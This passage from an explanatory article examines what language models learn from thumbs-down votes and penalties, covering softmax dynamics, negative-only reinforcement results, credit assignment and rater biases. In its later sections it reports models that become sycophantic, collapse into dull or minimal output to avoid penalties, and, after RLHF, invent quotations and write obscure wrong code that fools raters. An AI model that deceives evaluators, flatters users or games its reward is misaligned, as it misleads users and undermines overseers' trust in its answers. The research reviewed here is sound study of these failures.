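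These changes all concern signals of approval or taste, but *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to labels that come from running code. It keeps the 2024 formula for the overall label, including its reference point and two weights, but a program that looks convincing and fails when it runs now counts as undesirable.

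## Does a thumbs-down teach a model to avoid the error?

Training on a thumbs-down makes the rated response less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses become more likely, but the thumbs-down doesn't show which of them is right. Whether this training removes the error or replaces it with another depends on which other responses were already likely.

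### Where the lost probability goes

At each step, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the model has produced token $y$ and the response gets a penalty. The simplest training step moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\pi_y$ fastest. Differentiating the softmax gives the size of each move:

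$$\Delta z_y=-\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=\pi_y\,\pi_v\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

The penalised token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability.

A question has three possible one-token answers, A, B and C, and only B is right. The model answers A and gets a penalty. If B's probability starts at 0.3, one full step changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The table also gives the result if B's probability starts at 0.01.

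| | Wrong answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plausible: before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B plausible: after | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| B improbable: before | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.49 |
| B improbable: after | 0.38 | 0.0098 | 0.61 |

When B is plausible, it receives about two thirds of the probability that A loses, but when B is improbable, C receives all of it. In the improbable case, B's logit rises by only 0.005 while C's rises by 0.245, so B's probability falls slightly. With much smaller steps, B would gain less than a thousandth of the probability A lost. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

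Training continues after the first penalty. The model now answers C more often and gets penalised for that, which moves much of the probability back to A. B gains overall, but very slowly.

Errors to which the model gives a probability near 1 are also hard to remove. If A starts at 0.99, the factor $1-\pi_y$ shrinks the step so much that A loses only about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 9 points when it started at 0.5. The same factor helps preserve the ordinary grammar and sound arithmetic in a wrong solution, which are worth keeping. But the factor depends only on probability, so it also preserves high-probability errors.

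Stored votes can also penalise an answer that the current model would hardly ever give. Methods such as KTO adjust the logarithm of a response's probability, which removes the factor $\pi_y$ from the formula, so even an unlikely answer can get a large penalty. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.6, the right answer B with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer C with probability 0.1, and an old thumbs-down penalises C. One full step on the logarithm reduces C to 0.03, but it also reduces B to 0.26 and raises A to 0.71.

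Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2025. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeats their analysis, which shows the effect even in a simple logistic regression with several classes, so it comes from the softmax rather than anything specific to language. To reduce the effect, the paper proposes shrinking the penalty on answers that are already very unlikely.

### Training on penalties alone

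If a model already gives right answers a reasonable probability, penalizing its wrong answers might be enough to make it produce the right ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by splitting ordinary training into two parts: positive sample reinforcement, which updates the model only on its right responses to make them more likely, and negative sample reinforcement, which updates it only on its wrong responses to make them less likely.

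The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem. An automatic checker gave a solution +1 if its final answer matched the known one and −1 if it didn't, so the rewards reflected correctness rather than human approval. For comparison, the researchers also used PPO and GRPO, standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from right and wrong responses together.

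The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages, on the MATH test problems and two other sets of competition problems.

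| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

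On a single attempt, a model trained only by penalizing its wrong answers did about as well as the others. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat the untrained model on all three tests, while the model trained only by rewarding its right answers did worse than the untrained model. The gain on AIME was two problems out of 30, so it is safer to conclude that penalties preserved the variety of solutions that rewards removed. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that begin a different correct solution. A chatbot user who sees only one answer to a question, though, would notice little difference between the two models.

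Qwen3-4B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. Negative training brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that the original model reached with thinking mode on. Positive training did not improve its accuracy. The model could evidently solve the problems already, and penalties on its poor solutions were enough to bring this ability out. The researchers conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than introduce entirely new behaviour, which is what the arithmetic of the logits would suggest.

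Positive and negative training differ partly because of sampling. The total probabilities of right and wrong responses add up to one, so if training could average over every possible response, lowering the probability of wrong responses would be the same as raising the probability of right ones. Real training uses eight responses per problem and takes several steps on each batch. When the right answer has a probability of 1%, all eight responses are wrong 92% of the time. In that case, the model learns nothing from the problem in positive training, while in negative training it gets eight penalties that mostly move probability from one error to another.

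GRPO learns nothing from such a group either, because it scores each response against the group's average. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of responses, out of $N$, that produce any learning signal when each is right with probability $p$:

$$\hat N=N\,[\,1-p^N-(1-p)^N\,]$$

With eight responses, the number is 7.5 at $p=0.3$ and 0.6 at $p=0.01$.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that training with a reward model based on people's judgements, unlike training with a checker, can penalise a good response. Developers usually subtract the batch average from a reward model's scores, so if three responses have predicted approval rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, the last gets a penalty even though most users would like it. The results above depend on the fact that a checker's −1 always means the answer was wrong.

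### How well the result holds up

Penalties alone stop working if training goes on long enough. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy declined after hundreds of steps of penalty-only training, but not when they added the positive examples back at a tenth of their usual weight. This mixture also matched PPO's accuracy of 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, again with automatic checking. On a mathematical Qwen model like the one Zhu and colleagues used, rewards alone and penalties alone each helped, but using both helped more. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either one alone made reasoning worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone produced no steady progress and eventually led to garbled text, while with rewards alone the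 model began to guess answers without working through the problem. Whether penalties alone work therefore seems to depend on the model, probably on how much probability it already assigns to good solutions.

Penalties still matter. Tang and colleagues found that models trained on negative samples scored lower on the training problems than models trained on positive samples, but higher on new problems. In tests on the mathematical Qwen model, the best setting gave negative samples twice the weight of positive ones.

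Training that puts most of the weight on negative samples can also be unpredictable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two such runs with identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78.

### The Via Negativa argument

Results like these have encouraged the broader claim that people should teach models mainly by marking what is wrong. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that "Which response is better?" has no stable answer because it depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, such as detail and brevity. A model trained on these preferences learns whatever tends to accompany them, including agreement with the user. "What is wrong with this response?" is easier to answer, according to the paper, because a false statement, a contradiction or a leaked password can be checked on its own.

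Cheng also argues that prohibitions converge on acceptable behaviour, because each one removes part of the space of possible responses and later ones never restore it. After enough prohibitions, only acceptable responses remain, and the model can rely on its general competence for the rest. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirmations proves it. The paper reports no new experiments and relies largely on existing ones, including those of Zhu and colleagues. It also cites KTO as a method that weighs losses more heavily, although KTO's default weights are equal.

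The argument is strongest for prohibitions that leave plenty of acceptable alternatives. If a model must not reveal a password, almost anything else it could write will do, so it hardly matters which outputs gain the probability that the password loses. But a factual question often has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned not to name Mount Meru as Africa's second-highest mountain may name Mount Elgon instead, which is also wrong. Popper's asymmetry doesn't help, because refuting one answer doesn't rule out the others.

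Listing the errors in advance isn't possible for most questions either. A program could list all 899 wrong answers to a question whose answer is a three-digit number, but there is no such list of the ways a legal summary could mislead. Penalties can still work without a list if the model already favours the right answer over the alternatives. This was roughly true in the experiments on MATH, where the untrained model solved 63% of the problems on its first attempt. If the right answer starts with a probability of 1%, as in the earlier example, penalties mostly move the model from one error to another.

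A later penalty can also partly undo an earlier one. In the example with a plausible right answer, the first penalty left A at 0.41 and C at 0.23. If the model then answers C and gets a penalty for it, C falls to 0.19, but A rises to 0.43. Cheng's convergence holds for a list of rules, where each prohibition stays in place, but not for softmax probabilities.

The argument also assumes that answers marked as errors are wrong. A user's thumbs-down shows disapproval, and users sometimes reject answers that are true but unwelcome. If the model gives the right answer B a probability of 0.30 and a user marks it down, one training step lowers that probability to 0.23 and raises the wrong answer A's from 0.50 to 0.56. Cheng blames flattery on asking people what they prefer, but people who dislike being contradicted can express that just as well with a thumbs-down.

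Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would reserve negative ones for safety, accuracy and consistency. This division makes sense if someone checks the answers for accuracy, but even then the model will also need to be shown a right answer for many questions.

### What one bit leaves out

A thumbs-down on the Mount Meru reply also penalises its true details, such as the mountain's location in Tanzania. Working out which parts of a response deserve the reward or the blame is called credit assignment, and one bit is rarely enough for it. Identifying one false sentence among ten takes about 3.3 bits, and explaining the error or giving the right answer takes more.

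A label that marks an answer wrong doesn't identify the right one, a problem researchers met before modern chatbots. In *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning*, Riou, Jabaian and colleagues (2021) trained a spoken dialogue system partly by asking users whether it had understood their words correctly. Users knew what they had meant, so their answers were correctness labels. A "correct" gave the system an interpretation it could keep using. After an "incorrect", the system had to try other interpretations until a user confirmed one.

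Credit assignment gets harder as a task gets longer. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions by running several searches in a row. The reward was a graded measure of correctness, based on how closely the final answer matched the known one. Standard GRPO applies the same penalty to every step of a failed attempt. In one 7-billion-parameter model, about 44% of the penalised intermediate steps were probably sound. The researchers counted a step as sound if successful attempts at the same question had also retrieved all the documents it found, which is a reasonable proxy for correctness.

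One method reduces a step's penalty according to the share of its retrieved documents that also appeared in successful attempts. It also strengthens the positive signal on final answers to balance the negative one. Across seven question sets, the average score rose from 49.2 with standard GRPO to 56.7 with this method. Standard training collapsed into garbled text about a quarter of the way through, but training with the new method didn't. Because the method made both changes, the improvement can't all be attributed to the finer penalties.

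*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar limit in practice. Its search agent, rewarded only for a matching final answer, improved until about step 2,000 and then stalled below the performance of a smaller published model. The reward did not indicate when to search again or how to improve a weak query, so the model had to learn both from the final result.

The content of a penalised attempt also affects what the model learns from it. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) deals with problems that a model always gets right, from which it learns nothing under GRPO. The researchers created wrong attempts in three ways: replacing only the final answer of a correct solution, steering a half-finished solution towards a wrong answer, or having the model write a whole wrong solution. They favour the last, because replacing only the final answer makes training penalise good reasoning.

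Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, analysed how training changes the probability of words that good and bad responses share. If the good response is "I'm doing great today" and the bad one is "I'm doing great yesterday", training should change only the probability of the last word. In DPO, the updates on the shared words nearly cancel when the two responses are about equally likely. An older method called unlikelihood training can sharply lower the probability of shared words, and Tuan and Wang give this as one reason why models trained this way produce broken language. A single thumbs-down has no paired good response to offset its effect on shared words, so a model trained on such votes needs enough praised responses to keep ordinary words likely.

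### What written feedback adds

Written feedback can supply information that a thumbs-down leaves out, if the training method can use it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The training program then gives the model the question and the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer.

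For each possible token $\hat y_t$ at each position, training uses the change in log-probability as the reward:

$$A_t(\hat y_t)=\log\frac{\pi(\hat y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, that token gets a value of −2.2, and tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the mistake, and the token that should have been there gets a positive value. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative value.

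On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback came from automatic tests rather than users, for example as an error message with a line number, so the experiment compares detailed and bare information about correctness.

The method can also help when the only feedback is binary, by showing the model one of its own successful attempts next to a failed one. Average accuracy on science questions and tool use was 70.2% with this method, against 66.6% with GRPO, although GRPO did better on some tasks. So a model that sometimes succeeds can recover some of the information that binary feedback leaves out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that lets the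 model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to produce the revised answer at the first attempt.

Comments also seem to contain more information than scores on questions of taste, where there is no test output. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories. A stronger language model, standing in for a human expert, critiqued each story and scored it out of 100. Ye and Benton trained one reward model on the scores alone and another on both the critiques and the scores, using the same amount of data for each.

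When the story writer trained against the score-only reward model, the expert's scores started to fall within 200 steps, even though the reward model's scores kept improving. This happened again after each update of the reward model. The reward model trained on critiques was much more resistant to this problem, and the writer improved as much with it as when trained directly on the expert's scores. A smaller experiment found that critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. The feedback in these experiments measured an AI judge's approval, and the team ran each method only once or twice. But a score out of 100 holds more information than a thumbs-down, so a reward model trained on votes would probably be no more resistant than the score-only one.

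### When a model avoids too much

A model can also reduce its penalties by attempting less. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) to write posts for the social network Bluesky. The model earned rewards for resembling posts that had drawn approval in the form of likes, replies and reposts, and received automatic penalties for faults such as repetition and copying the prompt.

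The rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, and several penalties could apply to the same post. The paper gives the maximum total penalty as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another, but both are more than a good post could earn. The model reverted to repeating simple, familiar text, and at one point produced its own training instructions instead of a post. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half of a typical reward.

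Dull output can be the best policy under such a scheme. Suppose an original post earns 0.5 but has a 60% chance of penalties totalling 0.85, so its average reward is −0.01. A bare headline with a link that earns 0.2 and is never penalised is then the better choice, and the model would get no signal from the reward that the headline is useless.

In an earlier run, all eight posts in each batch had become identical, each consisting of a title and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that this was safe for the model because identical rewards produce no update. The lack of an update explains why training couldn't then stop the model writing such posts, but it can't have led the model to write them. The paper describes a prototype and reports no controlled comparison, so it shows a plausible way for training to fail but not how often this happens.

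Better-controlled evidence comes from mathematics. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied training that rewards short correct solutions, and varied an extra penalty on the length of wrong ones. A model that can't solve a problem can still reduce this penalty by writing less. The penalty led to collapse, defined as very short reasoning together with a lasting drop in accuracy of at least 5%. Removing the penalty prevented collapse in one run, but another run without it collapsed anyway, so the penalty isn't the only cause. The rewards depended on correctness, so reliable labels don't protect a model from learning to give up early.

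### New wordings and topics

A penalty on one question changes parameters that the model uses for every other question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses an approximate formula for this effect. If a model trains on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the change in its log-probabilities for the first token of its answer to another prompt $x'$ is roughly

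$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y)$$

The last factor, $\mathcal G$, is the change that the training example calls for, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal K$ measures how far the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same parameters, and $\mathcal A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. When $\mathcal K$ is close to zero, training on one prompt has little effect on the other, but a large $\mathcal K$ carries the change over even where it is unwanted.

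A thumbs-down on the answer "Mount Meru" should make a model less likely to give that answer to "Which African mountain comes second after Kilimanjaro?", but not to "Which volcano overlooks the city of Arusha?", where it is correct. The two questions are similar, though, and the vote doesn't distinguish between them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a badly placed penalty can spread in this way to a model's confidence on other inputs.

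The experiments with checked answers show that the benefits of penalties can extend to new problems. Zhu and colleagues trained only on MATH, but negative training also raised single-attempt accuracy on AMC23 from 41% to 61%. Tang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and tested them on science questions and programming as well. A method that gave errors ten times the weight of successes scored 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO on science and 1 to 2 points higher on programming. Both methods learned from right and wrong answers, so the comparison is about how heavily to weight each kind of answer.

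These gains are in problem-solving, where a model can apply a better habit, such as checking a step, to a problem it has never seen. Penalising a false statement gives the model less to reuse on other questions. The tests didn't measure whether a model penalised for a false statement would repeat it when the question was reworded. A user who presses thumbs-down would presumably want to prevent that.

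## What do people approve of when they cannot check an answer?

A thumbs-down can help remove an error only if somebody notices it. The user who asked about African mountains couldn't tell that Mount Meru was wrong, so the vote had to depend on something else, such as how the reply was written or whether it matched what the user already believed. Researchers have measured several of these influences, mostly using comparisons, five-point ratings or questions about trust instead of thumbs. Their results show what people approve of, except where a study used an answer key or a test.

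### Errors that raters notice

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

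Factual errors take more work to spot than refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 on refusals and 0.64 on factual errors. First impressions also affected their judgement. The researchers included some responses that belonged to a different prompt, and the workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

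### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

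| Tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the cautious answers least accurate, while the researchers rated them most accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between their 12.5% and 24.6% figures could be chance, but the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is too large to be chance. The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so their marks were supposed to show whether the answers were correct. They were paid 60 pence for each pair of responses, and many evidently relied on their impressions instead.

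Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score, at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters reward a confident tone. The cautious instruction did produce the lowest-rated answers, but it also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which probably explains part of the lower ratings.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to determine whether raters reward certainty or punish doubt. They searched four datasets of comparisons for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the responses that raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, so raters did not favour them. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Raters picked responses with doubt 9% less often than plain ones.

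Some of this dislike may have been justified. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer exam questions, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. Raters who rejected a hesitant answer were therefore sometimes rejecting a wrong one, but the datasets don't record how often.

The measured dislike of doubt is also much smaller than in the earlier invented example, in which 60% of users approved of a confident wrong answer and only 20% approved of "I am not sure". However, most responses that contain a "perhaps" still give an answer. A response that gives no answer is closer to a refusal, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters penalised refusals more than any other error. Abstaining therefore probably loses far more approval than hedging does.

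A plainly stated answer can seem as certain as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of the answers whose openings expressed certainty and chose to look up about 90% of those whose openings expressed doubt. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on the certain ones.

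### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined raters' judgements as a possible source. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had used for training and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model predicted the rater's preferred response from these features with 71% accuracy, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

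Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, although its rank depended on the settings of the analysis. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses, and truthfulness conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested what people prefer when they cannot check an answer. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of responses, choosing between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. For the agreeing response, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably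 when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on human judgements, behaved similarly. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false response above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction was short and had no explanation, the long, persuasive false response scored higher in 95% of all cases.

Chatbots of the time were strongly sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer beforehand.

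Sycophancy may also have causes other than raters' preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning stage, though some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. Pretrained models rarely gave up a stated answer when a user objected, while every version with later training did so. The later training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result alone doesn't show that raters taught the models to give in.

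### Users who receive wrong answers

Most of this work studies the models. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research for not examining how people perceive the behaviour. Several experiments published in 2026 did expose people to wrong or flattering chatbots. They measured trust, confidence and reliance rather than votes, though all three probably influence how people vote.

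The largest, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), had 3,132 participants in five studies. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the chatbot's advice was wrong almost every time. The table shows how often people declined when no money was at stake.

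| Study | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence also measured | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence question | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

In the second study, participants with access to the chatbot gave the right answer 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. Someone that sure of a wrong answer has no reason to press thumbs-down. But the researchers picked questions the chatbot would get wrong. Relying on chatbots is more sensible for everyday questions, which they get right much more often. The study also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded, so its results come from having an answer rather than from a particular tone.

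In an experiment at Penn State, described in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing an AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information in a style that varied in how conversational it was. McVerry (2026), in the university's article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the false claims more credible when the style was highly conversational. One such claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Similarly, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people agree more often with a search chatbot's wrong answers.

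In a third experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 7. Their confidence was 0.25 points higher when the AI was certain than when it wasn't, and 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small, but the AI's certainty accounted for about four times as much of the relevant variation as its correctness did.

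Agreement can raise confidence too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot's feedback confirmed their current idea and fell by 15.8 when it contradicted it. With an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points, which was statistically equivalent to the rise with confirming feedback. Sycophantic feedback also made people less likely to find the rule, and they could not have known this from the conversation.

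### What changes when people can check

Ratings track quality much better when raters can see it. Hosking and colleagues found that when one response in a pair belonged to a different prompt, workers scored it lower than the other more than 97% of the time. Workers also gave lower scores for irrelevance, refusals and bad formatting. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay on topic can therefore learn a good deal from votes, and so can one who wants working spreadsheet formulas, provided that users try the formulas before they vote.

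People can also learn to value doubt if they find out whether the answers were right. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 new people played 50 rounds of the capital-city game and received feedback after each one. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. When the chatbot expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players soon relied on nearly all of the answers it expressed certainty about and almost none of those it doubted.

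Another group saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% of the time afterwards, even though the chatbot's certainty by then perfectly indicated whether it was right. Players who had instead seen five hesitant right answers recovered fully, reaching 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. Still, the result suggests that users who discover confident errors continue to make worse choices afterwards. Chatbot users rarely find out whether an answer was right, and when they do, it is often after they have voted.

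People who can check an answer don't always do so. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, an icon warning of possible errors didn't reduce trust in the chatbot. Nearly half of the people given a button to verify the answer clicked it, and trust fell only among them, though they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always check and others never do, so votes on a chatbot's answers probably mix judgements of correctness with mere approval.

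Paying for accuracy helped somewhat in the film experiments. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with a chatbot consulted it less often and gave more right answers (17% instead of 10% in the second study). They still did worse than participants who had neither a chatbot nor payment. People who rate answers with thumbs buttons get no such reward for accuracy.

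### Training a model to convince its raters

The answers discussed so far came from models that had not been trained to win the raters' approval. Such training makes any feature of a wrong answer that wins approval more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects raters' judgement.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so the raters could check a few details at most.

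In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write tests for it. An answer key for the passages and an average of 34 tests per coding problem determined which responses were correct.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the passages, they used two reward models. One was trained to imitate verdicts that people had given, without a time limit, on similar answers and arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the responses of two models. Both reward models therefore scored responses by predicted human approval.

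Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built an automatic substitute. In a pilot, their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it didn't. They designed this reward to resemble a hurried human check, so it tests for correctness but leaves much of a program's behaviour unchecked.

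The raters then judged responses to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. They stated how confident they were that the response was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
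| Share of verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong responses that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but raters approved of the model's answers more often because they accepted more of its errors. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions doesn't explain the result. With the specific reward, raters ended up mistaken on 58.5% of the passages, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

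Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain their additional mistakes. The increase was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, making more mistakes after the model was trained.

Training had changed the responses. On the passages, the original model often argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up quotations with economic statistics, and the rater accepted the answer because of them. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, and they often passed every test a rater wrote. One such program passed only 27% of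 the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the rater's first test.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, using the answer key or the full tests, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This supports the view that the reward caused the problem. Training on a binary reward can make errors more persuasive if the reward reflects what raters fail to notice, but not simply because it is binary.

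In the same study, raters' quick verdicts on the programs had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, and 0.63 with one another. Raters therefore made many of the same mistakes, and averaging more of their verdicts wouldn't remove these. The raters were students who were paid to be right and could run the code, so the first correlation would probably be lower for chatbot users who press a thumbs button after reading an answer once.

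The models in this study were small by today's standards, and raters with more time would have caught more errors. But users seldom spend even three minutes checking an answer.

### How a small bias in ratings grows

Raters' biases are often modest, such as the six points for agreement with a user, but a small gap in approval can greatly change what a model does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact expression for this change from the formula for the best policy under a reward and a drift penalty.

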